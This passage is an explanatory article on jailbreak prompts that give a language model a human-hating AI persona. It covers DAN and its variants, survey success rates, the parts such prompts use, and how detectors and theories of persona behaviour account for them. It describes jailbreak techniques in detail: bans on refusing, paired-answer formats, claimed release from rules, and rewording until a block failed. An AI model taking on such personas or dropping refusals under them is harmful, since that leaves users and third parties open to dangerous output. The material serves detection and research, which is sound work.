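# Jailbreak prompts built on a human-hating AI persona, and the rules that detect them

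## Hostile-persona prompts and where they come from

A hostile-persona prompt asks a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to speak as an AI that despises human beings. Typically, the writer gives the model a new name and describes an AI that finds people stupid or repulsive and resents serving them. The writer then argues that the ordinary assistant keeps things from users because it is polite and protective, while an AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to keep anything back. The request follows, usually for something the ordinary assistant would refuse.

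Hostile-persona prompts are a small subset of jailbreak prompts. Researchers have mostly measured jailbreaks as a whole, so much of what we can say about hostile personas is inferred from other kinds of jailbreaks.

### What a jailbreak gets around

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes the usual stages of training in its classification of attacks on AI systems. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge amount of internet writing. It can then continue almost any text, including text its developer would never want to publish. The developer trains it further on good answers that people have written. People then compare different answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer trains the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This last step is called reinforcement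 learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. It limits what the model produces but does not necessarily remove what the model learned earlier, and NIST warns that attackers can target safety training to recover harmful capabilities.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its safety training teaches it to refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions, as IBM's *AI jailbreak* explains. A persona is a character that a prompt tells the model to speak as. Most personas are harmless, such as a tutor, a pirate or a job interviewer. A hostile persona is defined by contempt for humans or a wish to harm them.

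Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Willison (2024), who coined the term, complained about the mix-up, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test for telling the two apart. Prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else, while jailbreaking requires only a model with safety filters to subvert.

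The user who types a jailbreak prompt normally wants the forbidden output. When a stranger hides a command in an e-mail that an AI tool will summarise, the user is the victim, and nobody has asked for anything forbidden. The model may obey the hidden command because it receives the developer's instructions and the e-mail as one stretch of text.

The same hostile-persona prompt can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. A user who types it into a chatbot with no developer instructions is attempting a jailbreak. If the user types it into a shop's customer-service bot to override the developer's instructions, the attempt is also what NIST calls direct prompt injection. If somebody plants it on a web page for a model to read, the injection is indirect.

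The literature uses the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. IBM lists it as one jailbreaking technique. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of jailbreaks posted online, uses it for one part of a jailbreak, the line that tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions. A detector sold as catching "prompt injection" therefore may or may not cover persona jailbreaks.

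### DAN, and the villains before it

The best-known persona jailbreak is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), it came from a 22-year-old college student identified only by his first name, Walker, who posted it on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits the first guide to a different Reddit user and dates it to 15 December.

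Walker's prompt told ChatGPT to play an AI that had escaped the usual limits and could ignore the rules set for it. The prompt did not describe this AI as malicious. Walker told the Post that he wanted to let ChatGPT be its real self, not to make it evil, which the paper said others had tried to do.

Users were already giving ChatGPT hostile personas before DAN. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that Walker got the idea for DAN while scrolling through a forum full of deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT, and that he intended his own as a neutral alternative. The Post adds that he had also seen users make the bot speak as a teenage "mean girl". DAN seems to have contributed a form that other people could copy and adapt: a name, a story of release from the rules, and a reminder to stay in character.

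Users quickly copied the DAN prompt. Within days, some found that it no longer worked and suspected OpenAI of blocking it, though the company declined to comment to The Washington Post. Redditors changed the wording until ChatGPT complied again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. In February 2023, a user called SessionGloomy published DAN 5.0, which added a game. The character began with 35 tokens, lost some whenever ChatGPT slipped out of the role, and would cease to exist at zero. Users cannot switch ChatGPT off, but many people reported that the threat worked. SessionGloomy told Getahun that the task was fun, and partly a popularity contest with other DAN makers.

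IBM mentions two of DAN's descendants, STAN ("Strive to Avoid Norms") and Mongo Tom. pkgstats' *agent threat rules*, a summary of an open collection of 419 detection rules, puts DUDE, STAN, AntiDAN, RANTI and the "developer mode" prompts in one DAN family. Other writers kept the form but made the character a villain. AIM was modelled on Niccolò Machiavelli, and the "evil confidant" was a wicked adviser who took the user's side. The phrase "evil twin" is among the most typical terms in one large group of prompts in the survey by Shen and colleagues. Some prompts dropped the free-standing villain and asked for two answers to each question, one from the normal assistant and one from a character that contradicted it.

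### Unrestricted, immoral, hostile

These characters differ in the reason the prompt gives for their answering at all.

An unrestricted persona answers because no rule binds it. The prompt for DAN, the standard example, describes a character with no policy to follow. It doesn't give the character a bad temper, and DAN may be perfectly friendly.

An immoral persona answers harmful requests because it approves of wrongdoing or is indifferent to it. AIM and the evil confidant are examples. The character is usually malicious towards third parties, but it can be loyal or even affectionate towards the user.

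A hostile persona has contempt for all humans, including the user. This makes it the strangest of the jailbreak personas, because a character that loathes people has no obvious motive to help one. The prompt's writer has to give it a reason, usually by arguing that contempt makes the character frank. This argument is one of several parts the prompt relies on.

These types of persona overlap in practice. A writer can give one character freedom from all policies, a criminal past and a hatred of mankind, and many do. The distinction is still useful to anyone building a detector, because a rule that searches for DAN's name, or for claims of freedom from policy, will catch a hostile persona only where its author reused that material.

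### What people posted in 2023

Shen and colleagues provide the fullest record of these prompts from their first year. The latest version of their paper covers 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, collected from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Of these, 1,405, or about nine per cent, were jailbreaks. The first version stopped in May 2023 and had 6,387 prompts, including 666 jailbreaks. The nine per cent share does not show how common jailbreaks are in ordinary use, because several of the sources existed to share them.

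The researchers identified jailbreaks largely by the labels users attached to their posts. For the first version, they also had three people classify random samples of 200 prompts from the jailbreak set and 200 from the regular set. The three agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, which suggests that people can tell the two apart. Software may find it harder, because when the researchers mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to harmless prompts in which a user asks ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of regular prompts.

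The team then sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks into groups. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters, which produced 131 groups. About nine in ten held fewer than nine prompts. These small groups typically came from two user accounts and disappeared after 42 days. The larger groups lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts on average.

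The researchers named and described the eleven largest. The "Basic" group holds the original DAN and its near copies. The "Advanced" group adds a fictitious developer mode and other devices. Three more come close to the hostile persona:

- "Toxic" prompts require profanity in every sentence.
- "Opposite" prompts set up two roles, of which the second always opposes what the first has answered.
- "Anarchy" prompts push for unethical or amoral replies. They started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because the people sharing them asked one another to keep them off public platforms and so avoid detection.

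The remaining six are "Start Prompt", "Guidelines", "Exception", "Narrative", "Fictional" and "Virtualization".

None of the eleven groups, as the researchers describe them, centres on hatred of human beings. This is only weak evidence that hostile personas were rare, because the algorithm grouped prompts by spelling. Human-hating personas worded differently from one another would have been scattered among the small groups, which the paper does not describe individually. The survey does establish that prompts with themes close to the hostile persona (abuse, contradiction of the assistant, open amorality) were among the most widely shared jailbreaks of 2023. *Jailbreak Prompts and Malicious Queries* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorted 448 prompts of the same kind differently, into five categories and ten patterns.

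### How well they worked then

Shen and colleagues also tested the prompts on 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy forbade, from malware and fraud to tailored legal advice. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each kind. From every large group of prompts, the researchers picked five: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They put each question to each model five times with each of the 55 chosen prompts, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model answered the question instead of refusing it or talking around it. Another language model marked the replies, and it agreed with human markers on about 90 per cent of a sample of 400.

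| Model | Question alone | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column is high because the models answered many of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 helped with political lobbying 96.7 per cent of the time when simply asked, and slightly less often under a jailbreak, since some of the characters had no interest in the subject. Jailbreaks had a clearer effect on questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3 per cent of these when simply asked, 51.7 per cent with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best. Dolly, which had no RLHF, refused few questions even without a jailbreak.

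A foul-mouthed character had no consistent advantage in success rate, at least among the top prompts. The best "Toxic" prompt succeeded in 99.2 per cent of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 99.9 per cent on GPT-4. The best "Advanced" prompt, which relies mainly on a developer mode, reached 99.4 and 98.9 per cent, and it did better than the "Toxic" one on PaLM 2. The character did change the tone of the answers. An automatic toxicity scorer marked over 22 per cent of replies to "Toxic" prompts as toxic and over 13 per cent of replies to "Opposite" prompts, against 0.01 per cent for "Basic". One reply to a question about joint pain swore repeatedly and suggested that the user chop off his arms. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of contempt, because the groups also differ in many other ways and only five prompts were sampled from each.

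When the team repeated the test on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate had dropped from 68.5 to 10.3 per cent and the highest to 47.7. The model answered the plain questions about as often as before, so it had not become stricter in general. But it refused even a sum as simple as one plus one when the researchers attached the failed jailbreaks to it. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text regardless of the question. Future AGI, a company that sells a filter against jailbreaks, reports that GPT-5.5 blocked the classic DAN, AIM and developer mode prompts in its tests of July and August 2026.

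### Scoring a detector

A detector is a safeguard that reacts to the text of a jailbreak, and there are two broad types. A signature rule flags any text that matches a written pattern, usually made of plain words or regular expressions, a compact notation for sets of character strings. A good rule matches structural markers, the parts that recur from one prompt to the next, such as a new name or a ban on refusing. The main weakness of signature rules is the paraphrased variant, a prompt with the same purpose as a known one but different wording. A semantic detector instead classifies text by its meaning, using a trained classifier, a language model, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near one another.

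Either type can fail by missing an attack or by flagging something harmless. Take an invented detector and 100 prompts, ten of which are jailbreaks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless prompts | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are real attacks, here 8 of 12, or 67 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 4 of 90, or 4.4 per cent. People tend to confuse precision with the false-positive rate, and a vendor can make the same detector look good or bad by choosing which one to report. The four false alarms in the table are a small share of the harmless texts, but they make up a third of the alarms that someone has to review.

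## The parts of the prompt and the job each part does

A hostile-persona prompt typically has seven parts. It gives the model a new name and identity, declares the character free of the developer's rules, makes the character despise humans, and presents that contempt as a benefit. It also forbids refusing or leaving the role, sets the format of the reply, and states the request. Some prompts may leave out parts or put them in a different order. Researchers have counted most of these parts in persona jailbreaks generally, but have not counted contempt for humans separately.

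### Five categories and ten patterns

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected their 448 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and prompt-sharing websites, leaving out those that forum users had voted down. Three researchers separately read the prompts and listed recurring patterns, then agreed on a single list. Two coders applied this list to the prompts and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.873.

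The team then combined the prompts with questions that broke OpenAI's policies and ran them five times each on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Six people marked the replies. The success rate below counts every reply except outright refusals, even if it contained no useful information.

| Category | Patterns | Prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent | Claiming to do research or testing; claiming to joke | 10 | 21% |
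| Role play | A persona with defined traits; an imagined scenario | 141 | 24% |
| Structured response | Translating; continuing a given text; running a program | 42 | 20% |
| Virtual AI simulation | A more privileged version of the model; a version that behaves oppositely; a different, fictional AI | 218 | 27% |
| Hybrid strategies | Combinations of the above | 37 | 29% |

Virtual AI simulation and hybrid strategies worked best and drew out the most detailed harmful answers. But their lead was small, and results varied far more within categories than between them. The rates are not comparable with those of Shen and colleagues, whose questions the models often answered without any jailbreak. The results are also limited to models from 2023.

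A human-hating AI could fall under several of these patterns. It is a fictional AI and a persona with defined traits, and Yu and colleagues note that such personas are often rude or immoral. If the prompt sets it against the ordinary assistant, it also acts as that assistant's opposite. The scheme has no separate code for contempt towards people, so we can't tell from the coding how many of the 448 prompts used it.

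### A new identity, released from the rules

Writers give the model a new identity so that it will answer as somebody else. A name is enough to begin with, but they usually add a lot of description. In *JailbreakLens*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) split a collection of well-known jailbreaks into sentences and classified each by function. In the prompts that relied on playing a character, 208 of 530 sentences described the character, about six for every sentence that held a place for the user's question.

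Almost all early jailbreaks used some kind of pretence. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) identifies only two prompts in its collection that didn't. Pretence is much rarer in prompt injection. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) labelled 4,663 attack templates, nearly all of them injections, from thirteen public benchmarks. Only 13.6 per cent put the model in a different situation, a category that includes personas, simulations, fiction and games.

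A persona alone is weak evidence of an attack, because people often give models harmless characters. Even a name from the DAN family is not conclusive. *Jailbreak Attacks*, an unsigned guide to known prompts, includes an ANTI-DAN prompt that has a jailbreak's usual name and backstory but is written to make the model refuse more. Its character is far more cautious than the normal assistant and treats installing computer memory as a deadly risk.

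The claim to freedom presents the character as not bound by the rules of the model's developer. In some prompts the character has broken out of its restrictions. In others the model is supposedly running in a special mode, or somebody has supposedly already jailbroken it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) classifies 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students attacked an Italian language model. It puts special modes and claims of an existing jailbreak under "privilege escalation", and unfiltered AI characters under role play.

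Jailbreak prompts often claim that the character is free of rules. Feng and colleagues found that in the most frequent kinds of jailbreak, most of the sentences about the character described someone without ethical limits or responsibility. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which extracted tactics from jailbreaks by real users, lists denying ethical constraints and breaking rules among the most common themes. The wording also recurs, as in the prompts for DUDE and STAN in *Jailbreak Attacks*, which use almost the same sentence to say that the character has escaped the usual confines of AI. A text search can easily find such a sentence, but it may also match a short story about a runaway computer or an article about jailbreaks.

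### Contempt as a selling point

The next part asks the model to hate everyone, including the user. Feng and colleagues group all of a character's traits into one type of sentence, and Damianakis and Psounis record only whether a prompt sets up a persona, not what the persona is like. It is therefore unknown how common human-hating personas are.

Anti-human wording can also appear without a hostile persona. *Psychological Manipulation Attacks*, a page from the same guide as *Jailbreak Attacks*, reproduces a prompt that urgently orders a model to print a declaration of hatred for humans. The attacker wants the declaration itself, and the prompt does not use it to justify answering other requests.

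Hostile characters also have legitimate uses. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) is a benchmark of how well language models play villains. Its standard prompt describes the model as an expert actor, supplies a character profile and requires the whole output to stay in the character's voice. Convincing villains need to be unpleasant, so a detector that treats malicious role play as an attack would flag this kind of work.

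A hostile-persona jailbreak adds the argument that an AI with no wish to protect people has no reason to withhold anything. This makes the character's answers better than the assistant's only if what the assistant withholds is true, useful or entertaining.

A prompt may promise honesty, because the character has no interest in sparing anyone's feelings, or entertainment, with the insults as part of the fun. Or it may promise a character superior to the normal assistant, which it describes as timid and servile.

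Prompts without a human-hating persona also promote their characters. A DAN prompt in *Jailbreak Attacks* praises "DAN Mode" as more useful than normal ChatGPT, but attributes this to open policies designed to help humans. Another prompt in the guide has the model lecture the user on OpenAI's policies, call the lecturer a nerd, and then answer without limits. That prompt ridicules the cautious assistant, while a hostile persona also ridicules the people the caution was meant to protect.

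The hostile persona turns possible harm into a reason to answer. When someone asks for instructions that could injure a person, the risk of injury is ordinarily a reason to refuse. But the character would not care if someone got hurt, so within the prompt a harmful answer counts as good acting, and a refusal counts as bad acting because it shows concern for people.

The same standard also counts against safeguards short of a full refusal, such as a warning, a vaguer answer or advice to see a doctor, because each would show some concern for the user. To play the character perfectly, the model would have to leave out these features, which safety training encourages.

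An unrestricted persona does not require this inversion. Under DAN's prompt, the rules no longer apply, but injury need not be unimportant. A model could in principle play DAN as a character who is free to answer but declines because somebody would get hurt, a reason that a consistently hostile character would not have.

The argument is logically weak. An assistant may omit a claim because it is false or irrelevant, so the omitted material is not necessarily valuable. A character that despises people might also lie to them or ignore them instead of speaking frankly. The ban on refusing addresses this by requiring the character to help anyway.

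This account of the inversion is an interpretation of the text's logic, and it does not establish that a model follows that logic. For example, a model might respond mainly to the claim that the character has no limits and be unaffected by the case for contempt.

### Closing off refusal, then asking

The ban on refusing forbids particular replies, such as apologies or statements that the model cannot help. It often comes with reminders to stay in character, and some prompts add a penalty for breaking character, such as the loss of tokens in DAN 5.0. Among the 530 sentences that Feng and colleagues took from character prompts, 33 prohibited some kind of content in the reply and 35 repeated earlier rules, or roughly one of each for every slot where a question goes.

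Damianakis and Psounis class arguing a model out of refusing as social engineering, because it supplies a reason to comply, and forbidding it to refuse as output coercion, because that restricts the form of the response. Under this classification, a hostile-persona prompt can do both. It offers the supposed benefits of contempt as a reason to comply, and its ban on refusing applies whether or not that reason works.

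Output coercion appeared in 8.4 per cent of their 4,663 templates, and only 75 templates combined it with a changed situation such as a persona. The combination seems more typical of jailbreaks than of injections. Of the 24 templates from one of their sources, Agent-SafetyBench, 20 were jailbreaks such as DAN and AIM, 71 per cent restricted the response and 67 per cent changed the situation. The difference is large, although the sample is tiny.

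Harmless prompts also contain bans like these. Someone running a text adventure may tell the model never to break character, and a company may tell its support bot to stop apologising.

The reply format often calls for two labelled answers, one from the normal assistant and one from the character. The model can refuse under the first label and still have the second answer to write. If it refuses there too, the two answers no longer contrast, and it has failed to follow the format. The order may also help the jailbreak, since Damianakis and Psounis note that a model tends to continue once a prompt has steered its response past the point where it would refuse.

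Instructions about content and format made up 48 of the 530 sentences in the character prompts, though not all of these would have been requests for paired answers. People also request paired answers for many harmless reasons. A student may want the cases for and against a policy, and a novelist may want the same scene from two points of view.

The request is the only part where the user must state what they want. Shared jailbreaks usually have a marked slot for it, so that other people can insert their own questions. Searching for the slot will find templates posted on a forum but will generally miss them in use, because the user has replaced the slot with a question. The request itself may be plain. In the role-play jailbreaks tested in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), the harmful request remained fully visible within the story. Even a visible request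 does not establish the user's purpose, because a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a drug.

### Which parts made a difference

Yu and colleagues removed parts of AIM, the Machiavellian character and the most effective prompt in their collection, and tested the altered versions on requests for misinformation.

Renaming the AI made little difference to the success rate. Renaming the user's character, Niccolò Machiavelli, lowered it slightly more, perhaps because the name suggests amorality. The original prompt also used words such as "immoral" and "unethical" more than three times, and removing them all cut the success rate by almost half. Removing the ban on refusing also cut it by almost half, but a single short version of the ban preserved much more of its effect. The demand for detailed answers affected how much information the model gave more than whether it answered.

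This is the closest available evidence that a character's bad morals help a jailbreak work, but it covers only one prompt, AIM, whose persona is immoral but not defined by contempt for people. Calling a character unethical also tells the model that the character will do forbidden things, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of malice from the effect of permission.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the parts more systematically. They wrote four role-play prompts, divided each into a persona, a scenario, and a closing section with the task, rules and output instructions, and tested every combination on four openly available models. Without the persona, adding the closing section to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the closing section raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to the other two parts raised it by only 12.4.

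The rules and instructions therefore mattered more than the character in these prompts. That may not hold for hostile personas, because the four prompts used professional settings such as military intelligence and academic threat analysis. The persona was also added last in that comparison, after the other parts had already removed much of the refusal. Still, both experiments suggest that a detector should give considerable weight to the ban and the surrounding instructions, even when the character stands out more.

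### Written for the model, or for other people

A hostile-persona prompt may be meant for other people as well as the model. Its writer may want them to enjoy it and pass it on.

The AIM experiment supports the idea that a persona's immoral traits affect the model, but its name seems to matter more to users. Yu and colleagues observe that many DAN variants differ only in the character's name and work about equally well. A name that hardly changes the model's behaviour can still help users find a prompt, discuss it and credit its author. DAN 5.0's author described the work as partly a popularity contest.

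Contempt could attract readers in the same way, by making a prompt funny or daring. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, reports that many people jailbreak to explore boundaries, entertain themselves or get information the chatbot refuses to provide. Of these motives, getting information was the least common among the 168 men who had tried jailbreaking, and entertainment was the least common among the 60 women. An abusive character may amuse someone looking for entertainment even if it reveals nothing forbidden.

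Some lines could influence both the model and other users. The praise of DAN Mode's success reads like advertising to other users, but it may also affect the model, since Damianakis and Psounis list social proof, the suggestion that others already approve, among the techniques for influencing one. The case for contempt probably gives the model a role to perform and forum readers a reason to try the prompt. This is an inference, because the available evidence concerns other personas and jailbreak users in general.

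The user study by Yu and colleagues shows more directly how jailbreak wording spreads. They recruited 92 people, 50 men and 42 women, mostly aged 18 to 25, and asked them to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five or below out of ten and were classed as novices, and the other half as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made four groups of 23. Participants could try as often as they liked.

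Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the fake story, as did 11 of the 46 experts, and all of these requests failed. The experts generally did better over the whole session, and 41 of them imitated published jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing familiar excuses or the names of characters such as DAN and AntiGPT. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best results.

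Novices' prompts were more varied, perhaps because they knew fewer examples. Some presented the fake story as a way to protect people, for instance by helping readers recognise misinformation. This approach is almost the reverse of the hostile persona, since it makes concern for people the reason to comply. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer, so hostility was not necessary for a successful jailbreak, at least on GPT-3.5.

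People who know the existing jailbreaks tend to copy their markers, so a rule written for one prompt may catch others. When a novice invents a new excuse, the prompt contains fewer familiar phrases for a rule to match.

### The markers compared

Splunk, which sells log-search software, publishes a search for jailbreak attempts in prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot. It looks for phrases that assign a role, set a lasting rule or cancel earlier instructions, and it counts the different indicators in a user's session. Its description includes no indicator for contempt. Counting several indicators makes sense because each one also occurs in harmless text. The visibility ratings below are judgements based on how much the wording tends to vary, not measured detection rates.

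| Marker | Function | Visibility to a text search | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name and identity | Makes the model answer as somebody else | High for known names and common role-setting phrases, low for invented names | Tutors, game characters, interview practice |
| Freedom from the developer's rules | Removes the rules as a reason to refuse | High where the prompt uses stock phrases | Stories about runaway AI, articles on jailbreaks, questions about developer modes |
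| Contempt for humans | Removes concern for people as a reason to refuse | Medium: open insults are easy to find, quiet disdain is not | Fictional villains, satire, quoted abuse |
| Contempt presented as a benefit | Makes harm a sign of quality and refusal a failure to play the part | Low: the argument may run over several sentences without any fixed phrase | Requests for brutally honest feedback, insult comedy, essays on overcautious chatbots |
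| Ban on refusing or leaving the role | Rules out the reply that safety training favours | High for direct prohibitions, lower for hints and penalties | Text adventures, acting exercises, instructions to a support bot |
| Fixed reply format, often with two answers | Gives refusal one slot and demands something different in another | High for labels and explicit layouts, medium for other descriptions | Debates, comparisons, data formatting |
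| The request | States the output the user wants | Varies with the subject: some topics have distinctive words | The same question from a nurse, novelist or security researcher |

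## What the persona changes in the model's behaviour

A jailbreak prompt changes only the text the model has to continue. The model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, and so does its safety training. An explanation of persona jailbreaks therefore has to show how describing a character can get the same model to give an answer it would normally refuse.

### Competing objectives

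Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With most prompts, the model can do all of these at once. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argue that many jailbreaks work by setting these aims against one another, a failure they call competing objectives. The prompt is written so that a refusal would break an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text.

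The researchers tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3 per cent of them when asked directly. Telling it to open its reply with an eager phrase raised this to 22 per cent, while telling it to open with a plain greeting raised it only to 6 per cent. Rules against apologies and other habits of refusal led it to answer 25 per cent. When the researchers reversed those rules to encourage apologies, it answered none. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, since extra text alone had little effect.

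A model writes its reply piece by piece, basing each piece on all the text before it. Wei and colleagues suggest that the instructions first make the usual openings of a refusal less likely. Once the reply has begun differently, the model's training on ordinary text makes it more likely to continue, because people in such text rarely agree to a request and then suddenly refuse it.

Several parts of a hostile-persona prompt can create this conflict. The ban on refusing works like the rules against apologies. A reply format that starts with the character's name supplies an opening, which is also how Wei and colleagues explain part of DAN's effect. Contempt may also restrict the model's style. In the same tests, GPT-4 answered 22 per cent of the requests when told not to use long words, apparently because models learn to refuse in formal, professional language. A contemptuous voice would also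 rule out the usual courteous refusal but still allow a rude one, so contempt alone should not be enough to force an answer. This last step is an inference, since the tests did not include a contemptuous style.

Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will avoid the problem. The training objective behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 builds on, rewards answers that people prefer. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Even safety training therefore has to balance safety against other goals.

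### Mismatched generalisation

The other explanation in *Jailbroken* is mismatched generalisation. A model's early training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so it may be able to process a request in a form it was not trained to refuse. The paper's clearest example is Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of the harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 per cent, mostly because it could not interpret the input.

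Fiction about machines that despise people is common, and a language model was probably trained on a lot of it. If its safety training contained few requests addressed to such a machine, the model could play the part without having learned to refuse while playing it. How well this explains hostile personas depends on what each developer included in safety training, and developers have known about the DAN jailbreak persona since December 2022.

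By April 2023, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 already seemed largely resistant to hostile personas, refusing every request under both AIM and the evil confidant. It even refused a harmless control question inside role-play prompts, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. A combination of other tricks, with no persona, still got it to answer 84 per cent of the requests. Safety training can fairly easily cover openly malicious AI characters, so a hostile persona may benefit less from mismatched generalisation than an unfamiliar code would.

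Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the point inside a model where role play has its effect. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They then recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for both. Let **r** be the average difference between the harmful and harmless states without role play, and **d** the same difference with role play. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is:

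score = (**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**)

A score near 1 means the model still separates harmful from harmless requests about as strongly as before and in the same way, while near 0 this separation is mostly gone.

When role play had overturned a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply begins. When the model still refused, the score there was 0.26 to 0.30. The models had therefore registered the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but that difference had less influence on how they began to answer. When the researchers shifted the models' internal states back towards the values they have without role play, the best settings restored refusal in every case.

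This fits an explanation based on competing objectives better than a simple failure to recognise harm, at least in small models playing professional characters. But the internal changes involved more than safety. In a related experiment, an edit that undid the effect of the fictional scenario raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87 percentage points.

### A model as a mixture of characters

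A different account begins with the characters. A model learns from text by and about huge numbers of people, real and fictional, and can continue text in many of their voices. Later training then makes one voice, the helpful assistant, the default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call this the Persona Selection Model. *R²A* (2026), a paper on giving models suitable personas, turns the idea into a formula. With a finite list of characters, it becomes:

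P(reply | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) × P(reply | k, prompt)

Here *k* is a character, P(k | prompt) is the weight the model gives that character after reading the prompt, and P(reply | k, prompt) is the chance that the character would give a particular reply. The sum runs over all characters, but *R²A* uses an integral because personas can shade into one another. *R²A* presents the formula as a description of behaviour, which does not require the model to have separate parts for choosing a character and for acting as one.

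Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can play only three characters. The assistant gives a harmful answer 2 per cent of the time, a rule-free character 80 per cent, and a human-hating character 50 per cent. The human-hating character gives fewer harmful answers than the rule-free one because it may prefer to mock or mislead the user.

| Situation (invented) | Weight of assistant | Weight of rule-free character | Weight of human-hating character | Chance of a harmful answer |
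|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Hostile persona | 40% | 10% | 50% | 33.8% |
| Hostile persona with a ban on refusing | 40% | 10% | 50% | 53.8% |
| Same prompt, but a model that resists the persona | 90% | 2% | 8% | 10.6% |

The second row comes from (0.40 × 0.02) + (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.338. In the last two rows, the ban raises the human-hating character's rate of harmful answers from 50 to 90 per cent.

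On this view, the character description changes which character is likely to reply, and the ban on refusing changes what that character does. Safety training could work by keeping the model likely to reply as the assistant, or by teaching it to refuse whichever character it plays.

Bayes' rule gives one account of how a prompt shifts the weights. A character's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability of seeing such a prompt if that character were about to reply. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) formalises this with two components, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Three quantities describe them: the starting weight of the ill-behaved component, how easily the two can be told apart from text, and how badly the ill-behaved one behaves.

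In another invented example, suppose the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. The prompt has ten sentences, and each is twice as likely to precede a reply from the ill-behaved component as one from the well-behaved component. If the sentences count as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises them to about 10 to 1 and the weight to 91 per cent. This might help explain why jailbreak writers describe their characters at such length. However, real sentences overlap in meaning, so each adds less than the one before. And if a model's safety training contained many villain descriptions followed by refusals, a long description would be evidence that a refusal comes next.

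The formula can fit almost any behaviour if we choose the characters and weights after seeing the behaviour. It becomes more informative if researchers can find something like a character inside a model, change it, and predict what the model will do.

### Persona vectors and refusal

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), a team that included Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, found such handles in *Persona Vectors*. The general method is to run a model with instructions to show a trait, then with instructions to show the opposite, and to average its internal states in each case:

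**v** = average state with the trait − average state with its opposite

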